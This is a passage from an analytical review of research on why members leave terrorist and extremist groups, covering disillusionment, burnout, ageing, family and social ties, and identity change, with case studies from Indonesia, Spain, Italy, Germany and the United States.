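The 29 per cent includes every decision in which loss of faith played any role. In a conference abstract, *Returning to the Fight* (2021), Altier explains that the 16 per cent covers only exits in which deradicalization played a "large role", a qualification the newspaper article left out. The original paper uses the same phrase when it compares push and pull factors. If both percentages refer to the same set of exits, loss of faith was a major reason in a little over half of the decisions in which it played any role.

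Neither figure measures how many people still believed when they left. Some may have already lost faith without considering it a reason for leaving, and others, like Sarah, change their beliefs only after they leave.

### What memoirs distort

The comparison between voluntary and involuntary exits works only if both kinds of writer are equally frank about their time inside, and there is reason to doubt that they are. A man who left by choice has to explain why he left and why he stayed so long. Blaming incompetent or brutal leaders lets him explain both without admitting that he was wrong about the cause. A man who was arrested doesn't have to explain why he left, and if he still believes in the cause, he may prefer not to write about the group's quarrels. Some of the difference that Altier and colleagues found could therefore come from how people write memoirs.

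Besides justifying themselves, former militants may be pursuing political goals or making events more exciting for the reader.

Researchers can check an account against independent records. For *When Terrorist Disengagement Processes Are Consistent with Previous Violent Radicalization* (2023), Reinares and Vicente interviewed two imprisoned Spanish jihadists and then read the court files. The files supported important details of one man's story. The other man, whom they call Omar, had avoided or distorted some well-proven facts, but Reinares and Vicente judged that this made little difference to their understanding of why he joined and left. Court files are much less help in establishing whether a man was disappointed in his leaders than in establishing what he did.

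Copeland defends the use of such accounts in *Telling stories of terrorism*, arguing that they do more than persuade people after the event, because they show how militants understand the world and which existing stories they draw on. An article on GNET goes further, suggesting that terrorists act partly on stories they have heard and stories they imagine will be told about them. If so, a familiar story of a noble cause betrayed by bad leaders might influence the decision to leave as well as the later account of it.

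The memoirs also leave out the generation that lived under the caliphate Islamic State declared in 2014, because the latest of them dates from 2011.

### Disillusionment as lost trust

Windisch and colleagues suggest that these different complaints have the same result because they all destroy trust. They define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable because one expects others to behave well. In the model they borrow from research on ordinary workplaces, trust depends on the organisation's ability (it is competent), integrity (it is honest and fair) and benevolence (it means well towards its members).

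The experience of Paul, a former environmental activist, shows why vulnerability matters. The police arrested him at a protest that his group had organized hastily. He was willing to risk arrest if he knew about the risk beforehand, but he felt betrayed when bad planning exposed him to it. Marco, who belonged to a left-wing group, lost trust because he was getting up at half past four, sometimes without time for a shower, while other members had cars and were asleep in nice houses. Ashley lost trust because her group did not show her benevolence.

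The researchers coded 3,018 pages of transcripts from life-history interviews with 20 Americans, ten from the far left and ten from the far right. The table shows how many people on each side described each problem.

| Problem | Left-wing (10) | Right-wing (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability, such as poor planning or weak leadership | 6 | 8 |
| Low integrity, such as dishonesty or unfairness | 8 | 7 |
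| Low benevolence, such as indifference or cruelty to members | 5 | 8 |
| Infighting and backstabbing (a form of low benevolence) | 2 | 8 |

Fifteen of the 20 people described more than one of the three main problems. The published counts are slightly inconsistent, because the first three rows add up to 42 but the breakdown by person (five people with one problem, eleven with two and four with all three) adds up to 39.

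Left-wing and right-wing members differed most clearly in their experience of violence. Left-wing members tended to lose trust when outsiders had harmed them and their comrades did nothing, as happened to Ashley. On the right, comrades more often did the harm themselves, as in Jared's case. Windisch and colleagues connect this to the right-wing groups' celebration of aggressive masculinity. With ten people on each side, the gap between two and eight is large enough to take seriously, but the gap between six and eight could easily be due to chance.

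The study has no comparison group, and the researchers accept that they cannot show that distrust causes people to leave. They also point out that a member who deeply distrusts a group may never leave, because they have put too much into it or have nowhere else to go.

### What the people who stayed complained about

Kenney and Chernov Hwang asked people who had left al-Muhajiroun and Jemaah Islamiyah why and how they did so, and also asked people who had stayed why they stayed. Their 2021 study, summarised in Peace Science Digest's *Push and Pull Factors in Disengagement from Islamic Extremist Organizations*, used 58 interviews conducted between 2010 and 2019.

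The people who stayed shared some of the leavers' complaints about how the group operated, but they had not become disillusioned with the ideology and remained loyal to the leaders. Unlike many leavers, they had not shifted their priorities towards work or family, or grown out of activism.

Complaints shared by the people who left and the people who stayed cannot on their own explain why some left. They may still matter in combination with something else, and Kenney and Chernov Hwang found that no single factor explained an exit. People usually left after disagreements had built up over time.

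The importance of ideology here can be reconciled with the memoirs, in which loss of faith was seldom a major reason for leaving, if firm belief helps members tolerate bad decisions. A weaker believer might leave over the same decisions and truthfully give them as his reason, even though he would have stayed if his belief had been firmer.

This can't be the whole explanation. People who left Jemaah Islamiyah generally did not question its ideology either, so something else must have separated them from those who stayed. The difference may have been loyalty to the leaders, since those who left criticised the leaders' mistakes, dogmatism and choices about bombing.

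Current members may also hide their doubts from interviewers. They can complain about tactics to a visiting academic fairly safely, but they can't safely admit to doubting the ideology, so some who seemed to be firm believers may have had private doubts. An interviewer who met Sarah during her unhappy years could have recorded her as a committed member with a few complaints. Others may not have left yet. According to RSIS's *Will Jemaah Islamiyah’s Ideological Shift Lead to Wasatiyah (Moderation)?*, Jemaah Islamiyah dissolved in June 2024, which ended the membership of loyal and disaffected members alike.

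### Whether the reasons differ by group

The two Islamist groups had the same broad goal, but people left them for rather different reasons. The most common reason for leaving al-Muhajiroun was its confrontational style, which some activists came to see as counterproductive and harmful to their own communities. People who left also disagreed with the leaders about ideology, partly because one leader kept changing his interpretation of scripture, and they often mentioned burnout. In Jemaah Islamiyah, members disagreed about leadership and bombing. Burnout was less common there, which the summary attributes to members' long socialisation into the group.

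Their circumstances help explain the contrast. Al-Muhajiroun did not carry out terrorist attacks in Britain, so its members had no bombing campaign of their own to argue about. But they faced years of public hostility, and they had old friends outside the network who were getting on with their careers.

La Palm, in *Re-Purposing the Push-Pull Model to Describe Signature Patterns of Terrorist Disengagement*, argues that every organisation has its own pattern of exits and that researchers should stop pooling exits from different organisations to find a universal theory. La Palm compares four existing studies of different organisations, paying particular attention to whether former members still feel warmly towards the community they left. The argument that organisations differ is persuasive, but comparing separate studies exaggerates the differences, because researchers who ask different questions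 will find different patterns even in similar groups.

People's reasons for leaving also seem to depend on their position in the group. The Washington Institute found that the ideologues and former leaders who had renounced al-Qaeda all cited its misreading of Islam as a main motive. Their standing depended on doctrine, so they could be expected to give a doctrinal reason, and it may reflect how they needed to defend their departure as much as what caused it.

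Some of the variation may come from why people joined. Reinares and Vicente chose their two Spanish prisoners for having similar backgrounds but contrasting paths. Hassan, from Melilla, grew up in a family that did not practise Islam. Classmates mocked him as a poor Muslim, and he was drawn in largely through religious ideas and books that a Salafist group gave him. For Omar, from Ceuta, personal ties mattered most. The factor that mattered most when each man joined also mattered most when he left.

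If that pattern is general, a group that recruits through friendship should lose members when friendships sour, and one that recruits through doctrine should lose them over doctrinal disputes. The cases of two men selected for their differences cannot show that the pattern is general. Reinares and Vicente limit the claim to people whose motives stay stable, and motives often change. In *Interview with Dr. John Horgan*, Horgan observes that some people who join for company or excitement become more ideological the longer they stay. Such a recruit might join because of a friend and leave years later over a point of scripture.

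## Burnout, ageing and changing lives

Members also change for reasons that have little to do with what the group has done. They get tired and grow older, and many marry, have children or start to want a career. These pressures can affect someone who still likes the leaders and believes in the cause.

### Burnout, disillusionment and fear

Burnout is physical or emotional exhaustion from prolonged membership. Unlike a disillusioned member, a burnt-out member may still trust the group. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what would bring the person back. A year's rest might be enough for someone who is only exhausted, but someone who has lost faith in the leaders would want new ones. Marco, the left-wing activist who got up at half past four, was tired, but he lost trust because other members were still asleep in nice houses.

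Fear can make people leave even after a short time in a group. Tawfik Hamid belonged to Egyptian Islamic Jihad in the 1980s and left out of fear when he was asked to take part in a murder, a request that also caused him a moral crisis. *Disembedding Terrorists* (Muro and Levi, 2014), a review that compares leaving terrorism with leaving gangs, political parties and jobs, reports his case. It also quotes a former member of ETA who said "the fear was in me and so I left".

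Exhaustion and disillusionment often come together. Della Porta (2009), in *Leaving underground organizations*, used life histories and a large database to study former members of Italy's armed underground. Some of them spoke of "incredible tiredness" and of realising that their aims were impossible. Della Porta links burnout to the stress of commitment rather than to age, so young members can burn out too.

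*Promoting Exit from Violent Extremism* (Dalgaard-Nielsen, 2013) reviewed studies based on 216 interviews, mostly with former extremists in Western countries. Burnout seemed to push people out most strongly when they also thought the group was making no progress. This is plausible, since people put up with exhausting work more readily when it is succeeding. Researchers who list burnout and disillusionment as separate reasons for leaving may therefore sometimes be counting one experience twice.

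### What wears members down

Secrecy is probably the best-described source of strain. Fillieule explains in *Disengagement from radical organizations* that police pressure drives a group underground, where it cuts its contacts with outsiders to avoid infiltration. Members come to depend on a few comrades for company as well as safety. This strengthens the group at first, but relationships in such a small circle tend to deteriorate, and people burn out.

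Fillieule draws on the sociologist Lewis Coser, who argued that groups demanding total commitment make disagreement feel like betrayal. Members therefore suppress their anger, which builds up and makes the eventual dispute more intense. On the Japanese far left in the 1970s, internal feuds killed more people than the authorities did.

The German underground had similar but less deadly problems. The Red Army Faction (RAF) was a left-wing group that carried out bombings, kidnappings and murders in West Germany from 1970. Dalgaard-Nielsen reports that former members of the RAF and the Weathermen, an American militant group, complained that their supposedly egalitarian leaders kept privileges for themselves. They also described brutal "criticism sessions" in which the dominant faction crushed dissent. Former members of far-right groups said they were worn out by comrades who constantly questioned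 their commitment.

Danger adds to the strain because members must stay watchful even when nothing happens. Altier and colleagues cite two studies of ETA in which some members left because of the fear and paranoia that came with carrying out attacks. One of Reinares's interviewees was also angry that ETA spied on its own members and kept checking up on them, so this person had to worry about comrades as well as the police.

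Former militants also describe the after-effects of violence. Some from left-wing and separatist groups kept asking themselves whether they had been wrong about a victim's role, and thought about his family's pain. The results of a beating shocked some from the far right. These are moral doubts as well as sources of strain, and they can trouble someone who is safe and well rested.

Poverty probably matters more as members get older. A full-time militant usually goes without a proper wage and puts off getting qualifications. At 19 he may hardly notice the lack of money, because his friends outside the movement are poor too. Dalgaard-Nielsen found that members entering their thirties started thinking more seriously about a job, a career and a decent place to live.

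Long service may make people more likely to want to leave, but it also makes leaving harder. Fillieule cites the sociologist Rosabeth Kanter's argument that the more people have given up to join a group and stay in it, the harder it is for them to go. Those who have put in a great effort find it particularly hard to admit that it was futile. Muro and Levi similarly cite research on gangs in which newer members left more readily than founding ones. A member with ten years' service is therefore likely to be both more tired and more attached than one with two, and it isn't clear which effect is usually stronger.

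East Germany gave tired RAF militants a safe way out, which the RAF itself had sought. In 1980, eight members who no longer wanted to fight moved there, and two more followed in 1982. The East German secret police gave them new names and ordinary jobs, and some married and had children. They lived quietly until they were arrested in 1990, after the fall of the Berlin Wall. The hope of a normal life may have drawn them out of the RAF, but their new jobs and families can't have, because most of these came after they left.

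### Why offending falls with age

The rate of offending rises steeply through the teens, peaks in the late teens or early twenties and then declines, a pattern known as the age-crime curve. Criminologists agree that offending falls as people get older, but they disagree about why. At least four explanations could account for the decline, and each predicts something different.

The first explanation is biological maturing. As their brains develop, people become less impulsive and less attracted to risk. If this explains why offending falls with age, it should fall even among people who never marry or find steady work.

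Marriage and children may also explain the fall in offending. A father has less free time and more to lose, so if family life is the cause, single men should go on offending for longer than married men of the same age. Work could have a similar effect, but it should also help a single man who finds a good job, and not a married man who stays unemployed. A study of gangs cited by Altier and colleagues linked maturing to both family and work responsibilities, so their effects are hard to separate.

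The fourth explanation is accumulated fatigue. Altier and colleagues cite Hoffman and Beck, who proposed in 1984 that criminals burn out much as some terrorists seem to. This explanation depends on how long someone has been offending, so at 35, a man who started at 15 should be more worn out than one who started at 30. Another criminologist, Neal Shover, suggested instead that older offenders get better at working out whether crime is worth it, partly because they can draw on experience.

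Most terrorists join young, which makes these explanations hard to test separately. A man who joins at 19 and leaves at 31 has matured, has been under strain for twelve years and has reached an age when many of his peers have children. Any of these could have made him leave. Researchers would learn more from people who joined late, because their age and length of service would be less closely linked.

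Members also grow older while the movement is changing. Fillieule cites a study of American left-wing activists who, after the Vietnam War, began to care more about balancing their personal and political lives. They were older by then, but the war had also ended, the authorities had stepped up repression and the revolution looked less likely.

It is unclear whether terrorism has an age curve like that of ordinary crime. Muro and Levi note that most gang members start to withdraw in their twenties, but they found no comparable limit for terrorists. They point out that Osama bin Laden was still active when American forces killed him at 54. His example proves little, because the age-crime curve describes how common offending is at each age, and a few ordinary criminals are also still active at 54. To find out whether terrorism has a similar curve, researchers would need the ages of many members,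 including those who stayed.

Several of Dalgaard-Nielsen's interviewees said that front-line activism began to feel unnatural and awkward as they entered their thirties. A man of 35 may well feel out of place among teenagers at a street fight, but he could store weapons or write propaganda without embarrassment. There is plenty of such work. Of the people della Porta interviewed about their roles in the Italian underground, 44 per cent had done only administrative tasks. Some members may therefore deal with getting older by changing jobs within the movement.

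The mafia gives older men money and standing, which are reasons to stay. According to research cited by Muro and Levi, mafiosi seldom leave voluntarily, and most exits come through arrest or death. This suggests that ageing alone is not enough to make people leave. Studies conflict on whether older people who do leave a movement are less likely to return.

### Turning points

The best-known theory of how adult life affects offending comes from the American criminologists Robert Sampson and John Laub. They accept that childhood can set someone on a path towards crime, but argue that later events can change that path. Their "age-graded theory of informal social control" holds that different people and institutions restrain us at different ages. For adults, the most important are usually a spouse and an employer.

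In the account that Altier and colleagues summarise, a man who marries or gets a steady job acquires obligations to people who expect him to behave, and he risks losing the marriage or the job if he is caught. He also spends his evenings at home or gets up early for work, so he sees less of the friends he used to offend with. He may come to think of himself as a different sort of person, though Sampson and Laub allow that this can happen well after he has stopped offending.

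On this theory, a man gives up crime because he is attached to a wife who disapproves of it. A wedding should therefore make little difference to a man who doesn't care about his wife, and a burglar who marries another burglar gains no reason to stop.

Good evidence links marriage and work to leaving crime. Altier and colleagues call them stable predictors of leaving, for gang members as well as other offenders. Muro and Levi describe a study of young people arrested in Arizona, in which a third of the former gang members said family or work had been crucial to their leaving. Among women who had left gangs, parenthood and relationships were the most common reasons.

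The main objection is that marriage and work don't happen to people at random. A man who has begun to calm down is a more attractive husband and a more reliable employee, so marriage may partly result from the change it seems to cause. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing a man's behaviour while married with his behaviour while single. That rules out fixed differences between people, but he might still have married because he was already changing.

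Fillieule applies a similar idea to political militants. People take part in several "life-spheres", such as work, family and politics, and how much they value one depends on what is happening in the others. The birth of a child, for example, can make activism seem less worthwhile. This helps to explain why individuals leave groups that are running much as they always did, which disillusionment can't explain.

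It also suggests that going underground has opposite effects, because living in secret exhausts people but leaves them almost no outside life in which a turning point could happen. A militant with false papers can't easily take a permanent job or meet his girlfriend's parents. If turning points matter, they should draw people out of legal or semi-legal movements more often than out of clandestine cells. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

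### Former white supremacists

In *Leaving the World of Hate* (2015), Bubolz and Simi looked at how life changes affected people in a movement that mostly operates in the open. They collected life histories from 34 former American white supremacists, who had belonged to groups such as the Ku Klux Klan, neo-Nazi organisations and racist skinhead gangs. According to Pacific Standard's *What We Can Learn From People Who Have Left White Supremacy Groups*, 31 were men and three were women. They had been involved for between three years and more than two decades.

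That range in how long people stayed counts against the idea that membership has a natural length, after which people tire of it or outgrow it. If fatigue built up at the same rate in everyone, most would have left after a similar number of years. Bubolz and Simi conclude that many factors influence the decision to leave, and they do not single out marriage, work or age.

For more than a third of the 34, prison was the life change that came before leaving. Some became disillusioned there when they found that the group's promises of loyalty no longer applied to them. But Simi told Pacific Standard that even those who saw prison as a positive turning point had already been distancing themselves from their groups. Studies of marriage have the same problem, because the event that appears to have changed someone may have come after the change began.

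Bubolz and Simi also found that some of the 34 had kept ties with people still in the movement. In Sampson and Laub's theory, a new family or job works partly by replacing old companions. These people hadn't completely replaced theirs, which may help explain why leaving was so difficult. Seven of the 34 went back at some point.

The sample is too small and includes too few women to show whether family matters more to women than to men in leaving white supremacist groups, as it seems to in leaving gangs.

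### Former members of ETA and the Red Brigades

Reinares interviewed former members of ETA, a much more dangerous and secretive organisation. He sorted their reasons for leaving into structural, organisational and personal ones. The structural reasons concerned the wider political situation and the police. One man, for instance, expected the police and courts to start working together more closely, and decided taking part had become too risky.

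The organisational reasons were forms of disillusionment. One woman was certain that her leaders had sabotaged her operation so that the police would catch her. The personal reasons included fear, family demands and new religious loyalties. Reinares also found that burnout was a key reason for leaving, and time in prison often contributed.

The members gave these explanations after they had left, and another study, funded by the European Union, found something rather different. It compared armed groups in Spain and Italy between 1970 and 2010 and included interviews with former members of ETA and the Red Brigades. According to CORDIS's *Spanish and Italian terrorists disengage differently*, the former ETA members said that their arrest was the most important factor, and they still believed in their cause afterwards. Many of them may therefore never have chosen to leave.

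The Italians put personal reasons first, such as becoming a father or wanting to rejoin society. Loss of confidence in the group came second, and repression and legal measures mattered least to them. But the same project's broader analysis attributed Italian exits to policing, splits within the groups and legal incentives such as reduced sentences.

This difference may exist because the police broke up the groups while members were making private decisions, or because the interviewees preferred to remember those decisions. A man who left the Red Brigades after his son's birth and also got a shorter sentence for cooperating has an obvious reason to talk about his son. Both explanations could be partly true.

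Italian groups are also a poor place to study ageing, because few lasted long enough for their members to grow old. Della Porta (2013), in *Leaving Clandestinity?*, notes that only the Red Brigades survived for more than a decade, and they did so in crisis. The next longest-lived group, Front Line, lasted seven years.

### Does family life pull people out?

People who leave very often mention their families. Besides the Italian fathers, Dalgaard-Nielsen found former extremists who had wanted to protect a child or a new girlfriend from the consequences of their activism. Others said their relatives' quiet pain had affected them deeply. Many had left for practical reasons and said they still held the same views, although some found their views changed once they stopped seeing their old comrades.

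Families may matter less than these accounts suggest. In the study of 87 terrorist memoirs, pull factors such as families had no clear link with the decision to leave.

Coincidence could also explain some of the accounts. Many 30-year-olds have a young child whether they stay in a movement or leave, and those who leave may sincerely connect leaving with becoming a parent. Parenthood is also a safe excuse, because a member who says he has to look after a baby insults nobody. Telling his comrades that the leaders are incompetent could put him in danger.

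Having children doesn't stop everyone from putting the cause first. Ulrike Meinhof, a well-known West German journalist, had seven-year-old twin daughters when she went underground in 1970 and helped to found the RAF. She was already a mother by then, so her case doesn't show how the birth of a child affects someone who is already a member.

Family life probably matters most to members who already have complaints. Rachael, the former white supremacist, might have put up with the men in her group for longer if she had not had a child to keep away from them. This would explain why the memoir study found stronger evidence for push factors, since a child alone would rarely be enough to make someone leave.

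A family's effect also depends on what the family thinks of the movement. Speckhard and AbiNajm found that some white supremacists began to question whether their group was worth it when a partner left them or threatened to. These partners had influence because they objected to the group. Similarly, research on new religious movements reviewed by Altier and colleagues found that marriages and sexual relationships drew members out particularly when the partner was devoted to a different faith.

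A partner inside the movement can have the opposite effect. Renato Curcio and Margherita Cagol were married when they helped found the Red Brigades in 1970. Cagol led the armed raid that freed Curcio from prison in February 1975, and the police shot her dead that June. If either had wanted to stop, they would have had to persuade the other or leave both the marriage and the group. Sarah, the American neo-Nazi, was in a similar position on a smaller scale, because the boyfriend she kept lookout for was also part of her life in the movement.

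Parents and other relatives can keep members in a movement in the same way. In research on ETA and the IRA that Fillieule cites, fathers often brought their sons into the organisation, and sons joined to defend the memory of relatives who had died or gone to prison. The PKK, a Kurdish armed movement in Turkey, recruited whole families from the same villages. Someone from such a family does not get away from the cause by going home, and he may fear disappointing his father more than disappointing his commander.

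This complicates the advice that governments should encourage militants to settle down. Saudi Arabia has helped detained militants to find wives, and Muro and Levi think that research on gangs supports the idea. But the research supports it only if the wife and her relatives want the man to stay out of the movement. A man who marries into a militant family could gain a home and children and still face daily pressure from his in-laws to return.

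People sometimes leave a movement even when marriage ties their family to it. Nasir Abbas left Jemaah Islamiyah because he rejected attacks on civilians, although his sister was married to Mukhlas, one of the organisers of the 2002 Bali bombings.

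## Social ties that hold members in and draw them out

Mukhlas also had a younger brother in Jemaah Islamiyah, Ali Imron, who thought the target of the Bali bombing was wrong. Imron argued against it repeatedly but then helped carry out the attack. In Carnegie Council's *"Why Terrorists Quit" in Indonesia, with Julie Chernov Hwang* (2018), Chernov Hwang explains that Imron had always wanted to follow his brother and could not bring himself to refuse him. Such doubts might have made another man leave, but Imron's attachment to Mukhlas was stronger.

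Relationships inside a movement give members company and protection, and let comrades watch one another. A member who also knows people outside it may have someone who questions the group, a place to go and a different idea of who he could be.

### How members lose their other friends

Recruits to hate groups usually make friends there before they learn the doctrine, according to the research institute RTI International. In *Why they join*, Chernov Hwang and Schulze found that social bonds played a part in all four routes they traced into Indonesian jihadist groups: study groups, local conflict, kinship and schools.

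The new friends may then demand that a recruit drop the old ones. Anas, another of Chernov Hwang's interviewees, was attending two Islamic study circles when one of them told him to choose. He protested that the two taught him complementary things, but gave in. He chose the circle that promised to teach him about jihad, not yet knowing that it belonged to Jemaah Islamiyah.

Members whose parents already belong may never have had friends outside the movement. Chernov Hwang describes families in which the grandfather fought in an earlier Islamist rebellion and the father trained in Afghanistan. The son goes to the movement's schools and marries another member's daughter. If he leaves, he may have to explain himself to almost everyone he knows.

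Social ties can keep people in a group even when they dislike it. *Hate Exhaustion, Emotional Support, and Desistance From White Supremacist Groups*, a study of former members in the United States and Canada, reports that its interviewees lacked emotional support before they joined and got a "toxic" kind afterwards. Freya, one of the 22 former extremists Barrelle interviewed for *Pro-Integration* (2014), joined a far-right group at 16. She never felt safe with anyone in it, because someone who was her friend one month might beat her up the next, but she had also learned to treat everyone outside as an enemy. She eventually realised that many of her comrades did not believe in the ideas at all and stayed because "they just didn't have anywhere else to go".

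### What happens to people who leave

The pro-Islamic State group in Penatoi, a neighbourhood of the Indonesian city of Bima, shows how much a person can lose by leaving. For *Social Relations, Radicalisation, and Disengagement in the Pro-Islamic State Group in Bima*, Rahmah interviewed former leaders, members and supporters there in 2025. A local official estimated that 25 to 30 per cent of residents had once belonged to the group. It had its own school, controlled the mosque and sent out patrols against drinking and premarital sex. One leader, whom Rahmah calls AQ, had helped a follower named Sofyan find a job and a wife.

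In 2021 AQ renounced the group's practice of declaring other Muslims unbelievers, and left. Sofyan, who followed him, estimated that only 15 to 20 per cent of the members left. Those who stayed dismissed leavers from the school, barred them from preaching, and pressed women to divorce husbands who had left. They called the leavers apostates and refused to greet them in the street, and some encounters ended in fights.

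Rahmah's interviewees said people stayed out of pride, fear of ostracism and dependence on the group for money. Those who stayed might have said, more simply, that they still believed. Rahmah also found signs of continuing belief. Families began teaching their children at home after the government took over their school.

Jemaah Islamiyah treats members who leave much more mildly. Chernov Hwang told Carnegie Council that a member could go inactive, call himself a sympathiser and keep his friends, as long as he did not "shout it from the rooftops". This makes leaving easier, but it also keeps him among people who may ask him to come back.

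Some groups threaten violence against members who try to leave. Kalim, a jihadist in Barrelle's study, had been ordered to carry out a lethal attack in Australia. When he tried to withdraw, comrades he had thought of as family became abusive and threatening. CREST notes that members may also fear for their relatives.

### Trusted people, inside and outside

AQ's wife and Sofyan left the Bima group because they trusted AQ, even though he was in prison and their neighbours immediately ostracised them. The influence came from an insider, whereas researchers who study leaving usually look for it outside the group. AQ then talked one-to-one with two other imprisoned members, with help from the prison management and the counter-terrorism police. Away from the group, they could discuss religious texts with a man whose commitment they had once shared.

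It also mattered when wives learned of the decision. Some prisoners were able to tell them before publicly swearing allegiance to the state. One of these prisoners, Ali, won his wife's acceptance despite her parents' opposition, and urged his brother to follow him. Rahmah suggests that hearing of the decision directly from Ali made it feel less like a betrayal.

Close ties did not always have this effect. AQ's brother-in-law, also in prison, remains committed, and former members regard him as a possible future leader.

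Relatives outside the group have the most influence if they disapprove of it and stay in touch. Friends and relatives like this helped draw activists out of al-Muhajiroun, according to Peace Science Digest's report on Kenney and Chernov Hwang's comparison of leavers and stayers. In Poso, an Indonesian district with a history of communal fighting, pressure from parents helped some jihadists stop. Others whose parents supported terrorism remained unrepentant, according to RSIS's *Jihadist Disengagement from Violence* (2016).

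Parents can also lose their influence by rejecting their child. For *Parents' Perspectives on Radicalization* (2018), Sikkens, van San and colleagues interviewed 48 young people in Belgium and the Netherlands who held or had held extreme ideals, and 34 of their parents and sisters. When one of the young people, Jelmer, converted to Islam, his mother threw him out and told him he was no longer her son. "Well, so be it," he said. If he later began to doubt, he would have one fewer person to turn to. Only eight of the 48 had left extremism, so the study cannot show whether a break with parents makes people stay longer.

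### Chernov Hwang's Indonesian jihadists

Chernov Hwang makes the strongest claim for outside relationships, calling an alternative network of friends, mentors and supportive relatives the "linchpin" of successful disengagement and reintegration. Over six years, she conducted more than 100 interviews with 55 current and former members of Indonesian Islamist groups, 23 of them from Poso. She also compiled full or partial life histories of seven people, most of whom she met three to five times. She met one, "Yuda", only twice because he escaped from jail and joined an armed group in the mountains.

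Most exit research relies on a single meeting with each person, but she returned to the same people over several years, which improved the evidence. She found that few of them lied outright, but many began with a prepared story and said more once they trusted her. She could also ask about discrepancies between one year's account and the next.

She identified four factors that worked together. Two were disillusionment and a judgement that violence now had more drawbacks than benefits. For example, some Poso fighters stopped because the district had been peaceful for years. These two factors could get people to stop fighting, but not to rejoin ordinary society. Disillusionment rarely decided even whether someone stopped fighting, because loyalty to senior members often outweighed it, as it did for Ali Imron.

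The other two were new relationships and new priorities, such as work, study or family, and they helped people both stop and build another life. New friends could describe the enemy differently or point out that a leader's conduct did not match his preaching. They also gave a former member company when old comrades invited him back.

Ali Fauzi, Ali Imron's half-brother, had trained fighters in Indonesia and the Philippines. He later took a degree at a university run by Muhammadiyah, a mainstream Muslim organisation with about 30 million members. His lecturers praised him and the other students treated him as one of the class, which helped him imagine becoming a teacher. He gained new relationships and a new priority at the same time, as must often happen, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to his leaving.

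Chernov Hwang's sample may exaggerate the importance of outside ties, because she reached her interviewees through journalists, human rights activists and people who ran rehabilitation organisations. Former jihadists who know such people already have contacts outside the movement, and a man who left and spoke to nobody would have been much harder to find.

### Exit barriers and friends from the hated group

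Jensen and Simi (2019), in *Empirical Assessment of Domestic Disengagement and Deradicalization*, measured the barriers that American extremists faced. They searched a database of 1,473 people and selected 300 who had stopped offending, left a group or given up their beliefs. The percentages cover only people for whom they found the relevant information.

| Exit barrier | Share of US extremists |
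|---|---|
| Poor education | 60.6% |
| Close-knit group that included a friend, relative or partner | 56.7% |
| Non-ideological criminal record | 35.9% |
| Unstable work history | 31.1% |
| Substance abuse | 17.7% |
| Mental illness | 5% |

Islamists were the most likely to belong to a close-knit group, at 77.1 per cent. They were also the least likely to have left with the help of a changed relationship, meaning a break with an extremist or a new tie to someone outside. Such a change helped in 14.3 per cent of their cases, compared with 43.9 per cent on the far right and 41.1 per cent on the far left. Close-knit groups may have kept them from meeting other people, but long, isolated prison sentences could have done the same.

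All 300 had given up something, so these figures do not show how many people close-knit groups kept in.

The researchers compared 25 far-right extremists who had left their groups with 25 who had not. They recorded which of 24 barriers, push factors and pull factors were present for each person, then looked for combinations that went with leaving. The results depended heavily on whether someone had been to prison.

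People with a prison record tended to stay because of poor prospects, drugs, trauma or mental illness. Becoming disillusioned or breaking with radical relatives helped them leave only if they also got something like a job, an education or treatment. People who had never been to prison tended to stay because the group gave them money and prestige, or because their partners and relatives belonged. Better prospects played no part in their exits. Jensen, James and Yates (2020), in *Contextualizing Disengagement*, conclude that the barriers to leaving determine which push and pull factors can work.

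Leavers without a prison record consistently had a good relationship with a member of a group they were supposed to hate, usually a racial or religious minority. The method therefore counts such a relationship as necessary for leaving, but this doesn't mean that everyone who had one left. Sarah stayed for years despite having dated a Hispanic man, and she became friends with Black women only in prison, away from her old comrades. Kindness from an outsider may have more effect when nobody in the group can punish a member for accepting it.

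The finding rests on fewer than 25 leavers, because some of the 25 had been to prison. The researchers also relied on news reports and court records. Journalists like stories about neo-Nazis won over by a Black or Jewish friend, but have little reason to report that an active neo-Nazi gets on well with a Black colleague. Some of the difference between leavers and stayers could therefore come from what journalists choose to report.

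Interviews suggest that such contact matters, though they cannot show that it is necessary. In *Pathways Out of Violent Extremism* (2026), researchers at the University at Buffalo and Yeshiva University interviewed 15 former extremists and identified three pull factors: humanizing experiences with out-group members or other people unlike themselves, social support, and life changes that brought new priorities or opportunities. They also identified four push factors: the social repercussions of membership, personal risks, conflict within the group, and a change in ideological or moral thinking.

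The study usefully separates contact with the out-group from social support, because the two can help a member leave in different ways. A stranger's kindness may undermine a belief without giving the member anywhere to live. His sister might offer him a spare room, whether or not she changes his mind.

### Leaving as a change of identity

Psychologists use social identity to explain why a member might need a new circle as well as a reason to leave. Henri Tajfel defined social identity as a person's knowledge of belonging to certain groups, together with the value and emotion attached to belonging. People sort themselves and others into groups, compare the groups, and define themselves partly by the contrast.

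Raets (2017), in *The We in Me*, applies this to leaving terrorism. A member who leaves loses part of his sense of who he is and must find it elsewhere. Raets objects that the push and pull scheme reduces leaving to a mechanical weighing of reasons and neglects what happens afterwards. The theory also helps to explain why a hate group is especially hard to leave. The Society Pages (2017), summarising the study of 89 former white supremacists, describes membership as a "master status", an identity that took over everything else.

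The new identity a person takes on after leaving may be one they had before they joined. CREST's account of how people leave is called the Phoenix Model because several of the studies it reviewed described parts of a person's earlier identity re-emerging after the movement had suppressed them. If this is right, people who joined as adults with a trade and friends should find it easier to leave than those who grew up in the movement.

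Explanations that attribute leaving to a change in identity can easily become circular. If a researcher's only evidence that someone's identity changed is that he left, the change cannot explain why he left. To avoid this, researchers would need to measure how strongly members identify with the group while they still belong to it.

Barrelle's model describes what a new identity involves in practice. She interviewed former jihadists, Tamil separatists, right-wing extremists and radical environmentalists, as well as one left-wing militant, most of them in Australia. She concluded that lasting exit depends on engagement with the wider society, which she calls "pro-integration". It has five parts:

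- **Social relations:** how the person gets on with old comrades, former enemies and everyone else.
- **Coping:** health, practical skills and support from other people.
- **Identity:** a stable sense of self and other groups to belong to.
- **Ideology:** views that no longer justify violence, and tolerance of people who disagree.
- **Action orientation:** giving up violence and taking part in family, work or community life.

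A person can be at a minimal, cautious or positive level in each part. Barrelle thinks it is normal to be at a higher level in some parts than in others, and does not treat the levels as stages.

Kalim was at the minimal level in all five. He spoke of "breaking up" with his group, as if it had been a marriage, and said he would "absolutely" rejoin if it went back to how it was in the early days. He had hardly any good relationships apart from the one with his wife. He did not plan to use violence himself, but said he would support others who did if a religious ruling allowed it.

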